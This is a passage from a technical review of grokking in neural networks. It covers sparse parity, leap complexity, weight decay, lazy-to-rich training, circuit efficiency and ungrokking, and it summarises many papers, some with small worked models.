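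Barak and colleagues used the gap to prove that a complete two-layer network learns the parity under rather special conditions. The proof requires an even k and an odd n much larger than k. (With an odd k, the neuron above gets no signal from the relevant bits unless it also has a bias, a constant added to its input.) Each first-layer weight starts at +1 or −1 at random, which leaves the size of each gradient unchanged but makes its sign depend on the starting weights. Only some neurons have a useful combination of signs, so the proof needs a width of about k·2ᵏ neurons. The first step uses a batch of about nᵏ examples and erases the starting weights, so that the first layer consists only of the measured gradient. After that, training changes only the output layer.

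The relevant bits therefore emerge in a single step, which strongly supports the direction claim in this setting. But the proof involves no plateau, so it has no bearing on the progress claim.

### Evidence against blind search

Ordinary training uses much smaller batches. Barak and colleagues tried 15 combinations of network and width on parities of two to four bits out of 10, 20 or 30, with batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. With the best of four learning rates (step sizes), every configuration succeeded within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. In most, the error plateaued for a long time and then fell rapidly. These phase changes happened without grokking, because each batch contained new examples and the networks had no training set to memorise.

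None of a million runs succeeded early, which counts against the idea that during a plateau like this, random noise pushes the weights around until they happen to hit the solution. Blind guessing would produce some early successes. There are 4,060 ways to choose three bits out of 30, so if a million learners each guessed one set, about 250 would be right.

The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights. When Barak and colleagues trained from the same starting weights with different random examples, the loss curves were very similar. If training found the solution through noise, a new sequence of examples should have changed the timing.

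The time grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. Nothing built into the networks indicated that the solution involved only a few bits, and a blind search through the weights should take time exponential in n, whatever k is.

Barak and colleagues also increased the network's width to three million neurons and found that the time to success stopped falling. In a blind search it should have kept falling, because a thousand searchers working in parallel should succeed about a thousand times sooner than one.

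The networks' relevant weights grew during the plateau, and the loss began to fall once they were larger than all the irrelevant ones. The largest change in any weight since the start of training also grew faster than it did when the labels were pure noise. Both quantities are progress measures like those for modular addition, and they support the progress claim.

For larger n, however, the time to success grew faster than the original power law. Barak and colleagues suspect that small-batch training moves the weights away from their initial values before it has processed enough examples to detect the relevant bits at those values. In wide networks with polynomial activations (neurons that raise their input to a power), the error fell from the beginning, so a network can learn a parity without a plateau.

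They also trained networks repeatedly on fixed sets of examples, with weight decay. With a large set, training and test error fell together. With a very small set, the networks never generalised, and with sets of intermediate size they grokked. The paper's proofs don't cover these runs, which are the only ones where memorising and general solutions compete.

The finding about width seems to conflict with *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026), which proves that a network can make up for a shortage of examples with width. Width here means effective width, roughly the number of independent patterns in the neurons' responses. For sparse parity, the number of examples multiplied by the effective width has to reach about nᵏ⁻¹, ignoring constants and logarithms. With n = 50, k = 10 and a billion examples, the effective width has to be about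 two million.

The two results are compatible because adding neurons of the same kind need not add new patterns. In Singh and colleagues' construction, each neuron receives only a small group of inputs, and together the groups cover the combinations that matter. Their result assumes that the starting weights are not negative and that the hidden layer can't change while the gradient it receives is zero. A network needs only about k neurons to compute the label once the relevant bits are known, but finding that compact solution may still require a very large network.

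### Why the plateau takes up most of the training time

To prove something about the plateau itself, Barak and colleagues simplified the network. Their disjoint-PolyNet splits the input into k equal blocks, each of which contains exactly one relevant bit. It computes a weighted sum for every block and multiplies the k sums together. Under gradient flow, with the loss −y·ŷ averaged over all inputs, the irrelevant weights never move. If v₁, …, vₖ are the relevant weights, each grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. When all weights start at 1, the relevant ones stay equal and

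dv/dt = vᵏ⁻¹.

For k = 3 the solution is v = 1/(1 − t), so the weight grows throughout, but nearly all of the growth happens close to t = 1. The weight has doubled at t = 0.5, reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and becomes infinite at t = 1.

Accuracy improves even later, because the other bits in each block obscure the relevant one. Suppose each block has 100 irrelevant bits with weight 1. Their sum is typically about 10 in size, so while v is close to 1, the sign of each block's total barely depends on the relevant bit. With k = 3, the error falls below 49% only when v reaches about 3.5, at roughly 70% of the time needed for perfect accuracy. With k = 5, this happens when v is about 6, after more than 99% of the time needed.

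Barak and colleagues proved this in general for k ≥ 3. The share of training time left after the error reaches 49% shrinks towards zero as the blocks get larger, and does so faster for larger k. The theorem also covers starting weights drawn from a normal distribution, provided the product of the relevant ones is positive, which happens half the time. They also proved that, with small random batches and a suitable learning-rate schedule, the network succeeds in about (n/k)²ᵏ⁻¹ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

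For this network, the direction and progress claims are both theorems, with P = v. Testing the network's answers would detect almost none of this progress for most of the training run. But the network's design supplies much of the solution, because it already multiplies k terms together and has one relevant bit in each block.

### Targets that a network can learn in steps

Parity is an extreme case because no part of it earns anything separately. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare it with targets whose simpler parts do. Two of their examples use the same four hidden bits out of d:

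- the single product z₁z₂z₃z₄
- the staircase z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

In the staircase, the first term makes the label correlate with z₁, so the network finds z₁ quickly. Then only one bit in z₁z₂ is unknown, and the network can find z₂ almost as easily. The same happens with z₃ and z₄. The staircase takes about d steps and the single product about d³. For d = 50, ignoring constants, that is 50 steps versus 125,000.

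Leap complexity generalises this. When the terms of a target are put in some order, each term adds some number of new bits to those before it. The leap is the largest of these numbers, using the order that makes the largest number as small as possible. The staircase has leap 1 and the single product has leap 4. The target z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ also has leap 4, because its terms add one, two and four new bits. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that learning a target with leap L takes about d^(L−1) steps, or about d steps if L is 1.

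An intermediate term can therefore greatly reduce the number of steps needed. A product of ten bits out of 50 has leap 10 and would take about 50⁹ steps, or two quadrillion. If the target also contains the product of five of those bits, the leap is 5 and the estimate falls to 50⁴, about six million. Abbe and colleagues observed this pattern in a network with 300 neurons and d = 100. The error fell in stages, with a plateau before the network learned each new group of bits.

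These results limit the sense in which gradient descent can point directly at a mechanism with many parts. Training on the staircase function reaches the full solution quickly, but early on the gradient has a strong component towards the first bit and only very weak ones towards the others. The component towards the fourth bit becomes strong only after the network has found the first three.

Abbe and colleagues proved only part of their conjecture. Their proof covers two-layer networks with smooth activations, trained on normally distributed inputs with a new example at every step. The hidden bits must form nested groups that each add at least two to the leap count. This excludes the simple staircase, though earlier work they build on covers it. The training procedure is also artificial, because the first layer is trained alone, with its weights kept within bounds, before the output layer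 is trained.

For a single product, the proof also shows a limit on how early anyone could detect progress. If first-layer training stops too soon by more than a certain power of log d, the layer's weights have hardly moved relative to their starting size. In a sufficiently narrow network, even the best possible output layer then does barely better than a constant guess.

The related information exponent applies to targets that depend on a single hidden direction among d. At a random start, a neuron's overlap m with that direction is about 1/√d. If the exponent is k, the overlap initially grows at a rate proportional to mᵏ⁻¹. The disjoint-PolyNet follows the same equation, and the starting rate, d^(−(k−1)/2), has the same order as the Fourier gap. Abbe and colleagues point out that the information exponent describes only the start of training, while the leap applies to all of it.

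Both measures assume that the learner uses the label only through its correlation with other quantities, so neither limits every gradient method. *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning* (2026) describes later versions, the generative exponent and generative leap, which allow for nonlinear processing of the labels. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that reusing examples would greatly reduce the number needed.

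Deeper networks can learn products of many more bits. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) studies targets that contain products of two bits, products of four made from those pairs, and so on up to the product of all d bits. A network with about log₂ d layers can learn such a target efficiently, because each layer combines features from the layer below. With 1,024 bits, nine doublings lead from pairs to the product of all the bits, which would be infeasible to learn without the smaller products. The proof replaces ordinary gradient descent with a procedure that trains one layer at a time and discards features the target does not contain.

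What a gradient contains for one layer depends on the rest of the network. Barak and colleagues describe a three-layer network whose neurons square their inputs, trained to compute the product of four bits. If the first layer is trained without the layers above it, its average gradient is exactly zero. Training all the layers together removes this obstacle, and the network can reach nearly perfect accuracy.

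*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that a network learning a two-bit parity can learn a misleading shortcut first, so the easiest part of a target to learn may not belong to the general rule.

### How features emerge in group arithmetic

In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) returns to modular addition and other group operations. His framework, which appeared at ICLR as *Li2* (2026), follows the gradient from the output layer to the hidden layer of a two-layer network.

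The hidden layer learns about the labels only through the output layer. Its training signal is the remaining error multiplied by the output weights, and since those weights start out random, the signal is noise at first. The direction claim therefore fails at the very first instant for the hidden weights, as it did in He and colleagues' equations when the phases were random. Then the output weights begin to fit the labels. After a short time t, the signal contains the term

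t · Y Yᵀ F,

where F holds the hidden neurons' responses to the training examples and Y the labels, both shifted so that their averages are zero. The matrix Y Yᵀ links examples with the same answer, such as 3 + 5 and 2 + 6. The signal thus trains each neuron to respond similarly to sums with the same answer, which is a step towards the rule.

If the starting output weights are small, this term soon exceeds the noise. Tian tested this by starting the output weights at zero, and the hidden features developed faster. In deeper networks with little data, the gain was up to tenfold.

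Weight decay provides a second source of signal after the network has fitted its training data using almost random hidden features. It keeps the output weights slightly too small for a perfect fit, and the remaining error produces the same term, Y Yᵀ F, in the hidden layer's gradient, with a strength proportional to the weight decay. Without weight decay, the error and the signal both go to zero. In Tian's experiment on addition modulo 71, with 40% of the table used for training, the network grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but did not grok without weight decay.

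Tian's account changes how we should read the growth that Nanda and colleagues attributed to weight decay. The penalty has its own term in the formula for dP/dt, −2λ∇P · θ, but according to Tian, weight decay works largely through the other term, by preventing the data gradient from dying out. The data still determine that gradient's direction. Late growth that depends on weight decay can therefore be evidence that the data gradient points towards the general solution, although it doesn't show that it did so from the beginning.

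While the hidden neurons are still nearly independent, each one climbs an energy function,

E(w) = ½ ‖Yᵀσ(Xw)‖²,

where X holds the inputs, w the neuron's weights and σ its activation function. The energy is high when the neuron responds strongly to sums with some answers and weakly to sums with others. For addition with an odd modulus, Tian proved that every local maximum is a single frequency, so a neuron has nothing else to settle on. This theorem requires the complete table, weights of fixed length and an activation that squares its input (a linear term may be added). Memana's neuron that failed to settle on one frequency used ReLU, so the two proofs don't conflict.

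When training uses only part of the table, the single-frequency maxima remain if there are at least on the order of M log M training examples, where M is the modulus. The share of the table needed therefore falls as M grows, and Tian's experiments followed this pattern. With too few or badly chosen examples, other maxima appear at which neurons memorise particular cases. If all the training sums have the same answer, memorisation is the only maximum left.

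Near the boundary, both kinds of maximum can exist, and the learning rate may determine which one a network reaches. On addition modulo 127, with 20% of the table used for training, networks with learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 learned frequencies, while one with a rate of 0.005 learned a memorising solution with higher energy. The same gradient mechanism can thus build either kind of feature, depending on the data and the learning rate.

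Tian concludes that the network has to overfit before it can learn features, because the hidden layer doesn't receive a useful gradient until then. If this held generally, it would be a strong version of the order claim, but his formula for small output weights allows exceptions, since the signal can grow while the output layer is still learning. The analysis also assumes a wide but finite hidden layer, because the late signal disappears in the infinite limit. It doesn't include the time between stages, so it can't predict how long the delay in grokking will last.

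## Simple models that reproduce the delay

Test accuracy can jump late in training without the model discovering anything new at that point. The clearest example is a linear model, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. It can grok even though it has no hidden layer in which a circuit could form.

### Leftover weights

Suppose a linear model has two weights, and the right answer always equals the first feature. The second feature is zero in every training example. Gradient descent soon brings the first weight close to 1, and the model fits its training data. The second weight, w, affects none of the training outputs, so the gradient of the training loss never changes it, and only weight decay can remove it. If w starts out large, the model at first gives wrong answers on unseen examples, where the second feature is not zero.

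If decay shrinks w by a small fraction c at each step, then after t steps w has fallen from its starting size w₀ to about w₀e^(−ct). Let w_c be the size at which the answers on unseen examples become accurate enough to count as right. When the fit itself takes very little time,

delay ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / c.

With w₀/w_c = 100 and c = 0.001, the delay is about 4,600 steps. Making the starting weight ten times larger adds only about 2,300 steps, while halving c instead doubles the delay to about 9,200. The same formula holds for a model with many leftover weights if w stands for their norm, the square root of the sum of their squares.

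In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that the delay occurs in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. Their model has more weights than training examples. The data quickly determine one part of the weights, and the rest stays near its random starting values until weight decay removes it. In their default experiment, with 100 examples, 1,000 weights and c = 0.0001, the bounds imply that the model fits its data within about 1,500 steps but does not generalise before about step 12,000. The proof requires noise-free labels that follow a linear rule, and enough examples to determine that rule.

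Only some of the leftover weights delay generalisation. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, analysed a linear model with 60 weights and eight training examples. Eight directions in the space of weights affect the training outputs, 12 affect only the outputs on unseen inputs, and 40 affect no output. Decay shrinks the last two groups at the same slow rate, but only the group of 12 contributes to the delay. After the model had fitted its data, Kim paused training and made the weights in those 12 directions ten times larger. The training outputs stayed the same, and generalisation came about 1,100 steps later, as the formula predicts.

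Kim's model also used momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, so c depends on how the software applies decay. With a momentum of 0.95, the leftover weights shrank about 21 times more slowly when decay acted on the weights directly than when it passed through the momentum term.

### Delay without weight decay

Linear models can grok without weight decay if the training data cover every direction, but some only thinly. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) trained a linear model on random inputs to imitate another linear model. Errors along a thinly covered direction barely raise the training loss, so the gradient corrects them slowly. The test loss weights all directions equally, so it falls later.

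The delay depends mainly on q, the number of input features divided by the number of training examples. For a very strict accuracy threshold and a learning rate of 0.01, the model's formula gives a delay of about 40 steps at q = 0.1 and about 56,000 at q = 0.9. Above q = 1, some directions in the input space have no training data, and without weight decay the model never generalises perfectly.

Levi and colleagues also explain why accuracy can jump while the loss falls smoothly. They count an answer as right if its squared error is below a threshold ε. When the average test loss is 10,000ε, accuracy is 0.8%. Accuracy rises to 8% when the loss falls to 100ε, 68% when it reaches ε, and 95% when it reaches ε/4. They call the jump an artefact of the accuracy measure because nothing in the training process changes at the threshold. The test loss never rises in their model, so the model does not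 explain why it rose in the division run of Power and colleagues.

In other linear models, test performance does get worse before it improves. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) studies a classifier that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary. Its loss never quite reaches zero, so its weights keep growing, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. Eventually only the points nearest the boundary have much influence. If most of these belong to one group, they push the boundary away from its best position. The term that shifts the boundary then levels off while the weights keep growing, so the shift slowly shrinks. Because the weights grow logarithmically, halving the remaining shift requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

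*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* also proves that delayed generalisation can occur without decay, and adds that decay can keep a model from ever reaching a given level of test performance. The formula ln(w₀/w_c)/c therefore describes one of several causes of grokking.

### Grokking in Gaussian processes

In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) looked for grokking in a linear regression model with two training points and four features. One feature determined the right answer, and the other three were distractions computed from it (its square, its cube and a rapid wave). The weight on the useful feature started at 0.0005, and each of the other weights started at 0.9. Validation accuracy lagged well behind training accuracy from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000 and caught up by about epoch 2,000. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they needed these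 unusual starting weights to get a clear result.

Miller and colleagues' Gaussian processes grokked from ordinary starting values. A Gaussian process predicts an unseen example from the training examples that resemble it, and training adjusts how quickly that resemblance fades with distance. One task was to compute the parity of three bits hidden among 37 random inputs. The loss had a term for fit and a term for complexity, and the delayed improvement disappeared when they removed the complexity term. The linear regression also needed weight decay to grok. Miller and colleagues suggest that grokking may be possible in any model whose training trades error against complexity, although Levi and colleagues' model groks without that trade-off.

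### Does the formula fit real networks?

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, applied the same reasoning to transformers. Their law replaces the leftover weights with the norm of the whole network:

delay ∝ ln(‖θ_mem‖²/‖θ_post‖²) / γ,

where θ_mem is the network when it has just memorised its data, θ_post is the network after grokking and γ is the rate at which the squared norm shrinks. In ten runs on addition modulo 97, the squared norm fell from an average of about 3,700 to roughly 300. The formula gave an average delay of 1,251 steps, and the measured average was 1,000. This is a good match, but the calculation uses the final norm and the fitted shrinkage rate, which are known only afterwards. A version that uses only what is known at memorisation was off by 35% on average.

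Truong and colleagues found that increasing decay sped up generalisation only within a limited range. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 cut the time to generalisation from 12,700 steps to 2,100, a sixfold reduction, whereas simple inverse scaling would give a tenfold one. At 0.01 and below, no run generalised within 15,000 steps. At 2, only three of ten runs did, because the networks no longer reached a memorising solution with a large norm. *Omnigrok* (2022) had already reported a roughly inverse relation between decay and time to generalisation that broke down at very low and very high decay.

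The law fits the learning rate less well. It predicts that the learning rate times the time to generalisation should stay about constant, but the product rose from 1.7 to 10 as the learning rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001. Truong and colleagues also measured a shrinkage rate of 0.0014 per step and took the excess over 0.001 as a sign that the optimiser speeds up the decay. But shrinking every weight by 0.001 shrinks the squared norm by 0.002, so the norm fell more slowly than it would from decay alone. The most likely reason is that the gradient was increasing some weights while decay removed others.

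Kim found a similar mixture in a small network trained on addition modulo 17. The network fitted its training data after about 400 steps but took about 10,500 to reach 90% test accuracy. Across 27 combinations of learning rate, decay and momentum, the delay in the runs that generalised followed the predicted scaling almost exactly. But when Kim identified the leftover directions at step 2,000 and tracked them, the weights along them shrank several times more slowly than the test loss improved. The directions were turning as the network learned new features, which cannot happen in the linear theory, so the theory's explanation of the delay is incomplete.

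### A model that does build something

The linear models contain no mechanism whose parts have to work together. The following invented network does, and it is still small enough to solve. On training examples its output is

u + g·v₁·v₂,

and the right output is always 1. The weight u is a memorised answer, which contributes nothing on unseen examples, so the output there is g·v₁·v₂ alone. The weights v₁ and v₂ are two parts of a general mechanism, and either is useless if the other is zero. The factor g is fixed and sets how strongly the finished mechanism acts.

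Let e = 1 − u − g·v₁·v₂ be the remaining training error. With the loss ½e² and a penalty of c/2 times the sum of the squared weights, gradient flow gives

du/dt = e − cu,
dv₁/dt = g·v₂·e − cv₁,
dv₂/dt = g·v₁·e − cv₂.

Take g = 4 and c = 0.01, and start with u = 0 and v₁ = v₂ = 0.001. The error is then almost exactly 1. The data pull on u with a strength of 1 and on each part of the mechanism with a strength of 0.004, which is 250 times weaker. Both pulls are upward. For the progress measure P = v₁v₂,

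dP/dt = g·e·(v₁² + v₂²) − 2cP.

The first term comes from the data. It is positive whenever the network's output is too low and at least one part is nonzero, even if the parts have opposite signs, so the direction claim holds in this model.

While u is rising toward 1, decay has little effect and the two parts grow in proportion to their own size. Dividing their equation by the equation for u gives dv/du = 4v, so v = 0.001·e^(4u). By the time u is near 1, v has grown about fiftyfold, to 0.05, but the mechanism's output depends on the square of v and is still only about 0.01.

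Without decay, the story would end there. The error would go to zero, v would stop at 0.052 and the network would never generalise. Decay holds u slightly below 1, at 1/(1 + c) = 0.990, and leaves an error of c/(1 + c) = 0.0099. With that error, v grows at the rate

c·(g/(1 + c) − 1) = 0.0296

per unit of time and doubles about every 23 units. As in Tian's analysis of group arithmetic, decay helps by keeping the data gradient alive, while its direct effect on the mechanism is to shrink it. If g were smaller than 1 + c, the shrinking would win and the mechanism would disappear.

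Solving the equations gives this timeline:

| Time | v₁ and v₂ | Output on training examples | Output on unseen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.147 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 194 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| limit | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

If an output above 0.5 counts as correct, the network classifies training examples correctly from time 0.7 onward and unseen examples from time 194 onward. With a learning rate of 0.01, these times correspond to steps 70 and 19,400. Accuracy on unseen examples jumps from 0 to 100%, although the mechanism has been growing from the first step.

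At its slow initial rate, v would have taken about 66 units of time to grow from 0.05 to 0.35. It actually takes three times as long because the growing mechanism reduces the error that drives its growth. For v to keep growing, the memorised answer has to shrink, and it can shrink no faster than decay allows. It never disappears completely, since u is still 1/g, or 0.25, at the end.

The relative strength of the first gradient does not determine which solution wins. If v₁ and v₂ start at 0.1, the first gradient is still 2.5 times stronger on u, but the mechanism grows so quickly that the network answers both training and unseen examples correctly before time 1, so there is no grokking. The order claim therefore depends on the starting weights, even though the direction claim is true in both cases.

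### Lazy and rich training

In the invented network, one weight is built to memorise. A real network has no such weight, but it can behave as if it had. When its weights move very little from their starting values w₀, its output for an input x is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

This is a linear model. Its features are the entries of ∇f(w₀, x), which measure how sensitive the output is to each weight, and they stay fixed during training. Researchers call this lazy training. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the features. A lazy network can fit its training data, but it generalises well only if its random initial features suit the task.

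*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposes that networks grok when they start lazy and become rich later. Its main example is a two-layer network that learns the square of a hidden weighted sum of D inputs. The network needs on the order of D² examples to generalise with its initial features (the lazy regime), but only about D if it learns new ones (the rich regime). For D = 100, ignoring constants, a network with between 100 and 10,000 examples can generalise only by changing its features.

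Training first uses the linear part of the neurons to fit the square, which raises the test loss. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the neurons begin to line up with the hidden sum, and the test loss falls. Kumar and colleagues used no weight decay, and the norm of the weights rose during training, so shrinking leftover weights can't explain this case. Only the training error drives changes in the weights, and though it is small by then, it is still enough to reshape the features.

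Kumar and colleagues could control the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, so training stays lazy for longer. With a small constant, features change from the beginning and the delay vanishes. Changing the constant also controlled the delay in the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues argue that the large starting weights *Omnigrok* used to produce grokking on images, text and molecules have the same effect as a large constant.

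### Early and late solutions

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that training can favour one solution early and another late. They multiplied the starting weights by a large number α and used a small weight decay λ. At first, the weights are approximately their starting values times αe^(−λt). Their size shrinks, but their direction hardly changes. As long as they are large, a slight turn is enough to fit the data, and the network remains lazy. When αe^(−λt) gets down to about 1, this no longer works and the features have to change. That happens at

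t ≈ ln(α)/λ,

which is the delay formula again, with a starting size of α and a critical size of 1. The switch is sharp. For any small fraction δ, the network still has the lazy solution at (1 − δ)·ln(α)/λ, and by (1 + δ)·ln(α)/λ it has moved to the late one, which fits the data with weights of small norm.

Slides published by Microsoft (2024) illustrate this with a multiplication table for the numbers 1 to 3. The learner sees five of the nine cells. The early solution matches those five and puts 0 in the others. The late solution builds the table from as few patterns as possible and fills the gaps correctly with 2, 2, 4 and 9.

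The late solution can generalise worse than the early one. Lyu and colleagues also constructed data on which their model first reached perfect test accuracy and then suddenly lost much of it, which they called misgrokking. In their setting, long training leads to weights of small norm, and whether these generalise depends on the task.

The proof also gives a plateau without the steady growth that the progress claim requires. In the limit of very large α, the network still gives the lazy solution's answers after 90% or 99% of the time to the switch has passed, so a progress measure based on its outputs would stay flat until the switch. The limit is an idealisation, and the proof excludes ReLU networks because it needs smooth neurons. Xu and colleagues point out that the proof guarantees only that the late weights satisfy necessary conditions for the smallest norm. Lyu and colleagues therefore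 had to show separately, in examples such as the incomplete table, that the late solution generalises.

### What a test curve can prove

A test curve shows whether a network's answers on unseen examples improved after it had fitted its training data, and how long that took. A delayed improvement doesn't establish that the network built a new mechanism in the meantime, because a linear model produces the same pattern by losing a useless weight.

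Repeating the run with different amounts of decay doesn't resolve this. Halving c doubles the delay in the linear model and nearly doubles the time to generalisation in the invented network, from 194 to about 384. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) states more generally that the delay scales inversely with the product of the learning rate and the weight decay, whether or not the features change.

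An intervention during the plateau separates the two cases. Deleting the leftover weight from the linear model just after it has fitted its data makes it generalise at once, because the general solution was already complete. Deleting u from the invented network at time 10 leaves an output of 0.02 where it should be 1. The same deletion at time 150 leaves 0.40, so the mechanism has grown in between. Nanda and colleagues' restricted loss is a test of this kind, and it improved gradually during the plateau, as in the invented network. Their transformer was therefore doing more than shedding leftover weights, although its test curve alone could not have shown this.

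## Experiments that create, remove or reverse grokking

Researchers can lengthen, shorten or remove the delay in real networks by changing the starting weights, the amount of data or the optimiser. They can also make a network that has grokked go back to memorising. These experiments are mainly relevant to the order claim, because they change which solution controls the output and when.

### Large starting weights

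In *Omnigrok*, Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark measured how the loss depends on the norm of the weights by training networks at many fixed norms, rescaling the weights after every step. With little data, the training loss was L-shaped, high at small norms and close to zero at all larger ones. The test loss was U-shaped, lowest at an intermediate norm. A network that starts with a norm too large for good test results can therefore fit its training data with little change to its weights. It then needs weight decay, or some weaker effect, to reduce the norm before it does well on test data.

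This suggested a recipe for producing grokking on tasks where it normally doesn't appear: use less data and multiply the starting weights.

| Task | Training examples | Starting weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,000 of 60,000 | enlarged, ninefold in some runs | test accuracy rises long after the network fits its data |
| Judging film reviews (IMDb) | 1,000 | × 6 | data fitted within 100 steps, generalisation from about step 1,000 |
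| Predicting a property of molecules (QM9) | 200 | × 3 | test loss drops sharply around step 10,000 |

The molecule experiment gives the clearest evidence about the effect of starting weights, because Liu and colleagues used no weight decay and the same network with ordinary starting weights did not grok. In the film-review comparison, they changed both the weight decay and the starting weights, and the improvement was more gradual than in arithmetic. With the full set of reviews, training and test error depended on the weight norm in similar ways, which rules out this kind of grokking.

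They also removed the delay from Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformer by starting the weights at 0.8 times their usual size and holding the norm there. Training and test accuracy then rose nearly together. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) cites a similar result by Yıldırım, who bounded the size of a network's internal signals and made grokking begin more than 20 times sooner. The same paper reports a parity task (three relevant bits out of 20) in which the norm was no larger at memorisation than after generalisation, and there was no delay.

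Networks trained on arithmetic grok from ordinary starting weights, unlike digit classifiers. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each task depends on learning new features. A classifier can reach about 95% accuracy on digits using the raw images, so better features add only the last few points. In modular addition, learning the right features raises accuracy from chance to 100%.

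### What each circuit costs

The norm of a whole network doesn't show how much of that norm belongs to each solution. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) compared the individual circuits. They trained their networks with cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the score for the right answer grows relative to the others. Training therefore favors larger scores, while weight decay penalizes the weights that produce them. A circuit is efficient if it produces large scores with a small norm.

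On this account a network groks if the general circuit is slower to learn than the memorising one but more efficient. Weight decay then shifts weight from one to the other after the data are fitted. The size of the shift follows from a short calculation. Let w_G and w_M be the strengths of the general and the memorising circuit, and P_G and P_M their norms at strength 1. In an idealised network with κ layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ, so a circuit of strength w has the norm w^(1/κ)·P. On training examples both circuits raise the right answer's score, so the training loss depends only on the sum w_G + w_M. If the squared norms add up and κ is less than 2, the cheapest way to reach a given sum is

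w_G / w_M = (P_M / P_G)^(2κ/(2 − κ)).

Varma and colleagues simulated two such circuits with κ = 1.2, P_G = 1 and P_M = 2. The exponent is then 3, so the general circuit ends up eight times as strong as the memorising one. If κ is greater than 2, the weight-decay penalty is lowest when one circuit has all the strength. They made the general circuit learn slowly by starting one of its weights at 0.005, compared with 1 for the memorising circuit. The general circuit became noticeable only after about 2,500 steps and then took over. When they raised P_G to 4, it never grew. When both circuits learned at the same speed, training and test loss fell together.

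In a real transformer, they estimated each circuit's contribution from the frequencies in the scores. In one run on addition modulo 113, training accuracy was perfect by step 200. By step 1,500, the general circuit contributed more to the right answer's score than the memorising one did, but the test loss didn't start to fall until around step 3,500. This fits the progress claim, though the method tends to count some of the memorising circuit's contribution as the general circuit's.

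### The critical dataset size

A lookup table needs another entry for each new example, but a rule that already covers the example needs no change. The memorising circuit's norm, P_M, should therefore rise with the number of training examples, D, while the generalising circuit's norm, P_G, stays the same. The critical dataset size is the value of D at which the two circuits are equally efficient, and below it the memorising circuit is more efficient.

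Suppose, for illustration, that P_M² is proportional to D and that the critical size is 1,000. With κ = 1.2, the ratio w_G/w_M is (D/1,000)^1.5, which gives 0.35 at 500 examples, 1 at 1,000 and 2.8 at 2,000. The ratio changes smoothly, but if the memorising circuit gives confident wrong answers on unseen examples, the network's answers flip from wrong to right as the ratio passes 1. The strength of weight decay does not appear in the formula, so it should not affect the dataset size at which the answers flip.

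Varma and colleagues tested the assumption about how large a norm each kind of circuit needs by training networks to have only one kind. They used random labels to get networks that could only memorise. To get networks with general circuits, they trained on large datasets and kept those in which the known algorithm produced more than 95% of the scores' size. With more data, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to reach the same score, but the general ones did not. Results varied widely with the random start, and the most efficient memorising circuits needed a smaller norm than some general ones.

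### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If memorising is more efficient than generalising below the critical size, a network that has grokked should return to memorising when it is trained further on fewer examples than that. Varma and colleagues predicted this before they observed it, and named it ungrokking. They trained transformers on all 12,769 sums modulo 113 until they got every sum right, then continued training on random subsets of seven sizes, from 390 to 1,494 sums, with ten random starts for each size.

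On the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell almost to zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The drop from high to low accuracy was sharp, and the curves were almost the same for different strengths of weight decay. Ungrokking also occurred in nine other tasks in modular arithmetic and permutation groups, and in most of them the turning point did not depend on weight decay.

Networks often forget old skills when they learn new material, but these networks received none. Training moved them away from the general solution even though it already answered every remaining example correctly. In terms of the formula for dP/dt, the combined effect of loss and weight decay can weaken the general solution even after it is complete. Whether it grows therefore depends on the data as well as the task.

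Near the critical size, the two circuits might also end up equally strong. Varma and colleagues looked for this in 200 runs from random weights, with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples. At least six runs ended at middling test accuracy, one of them at 83%, which they called semi-grokking. Many other runs paused partway before improving further. A run with 1,532 examples reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100% as its norm suddenly dropped, probably because a more efficient version of the general circuit had taken longer to form. Semi-grokking supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory allows semi-grokking but doesn't require it.

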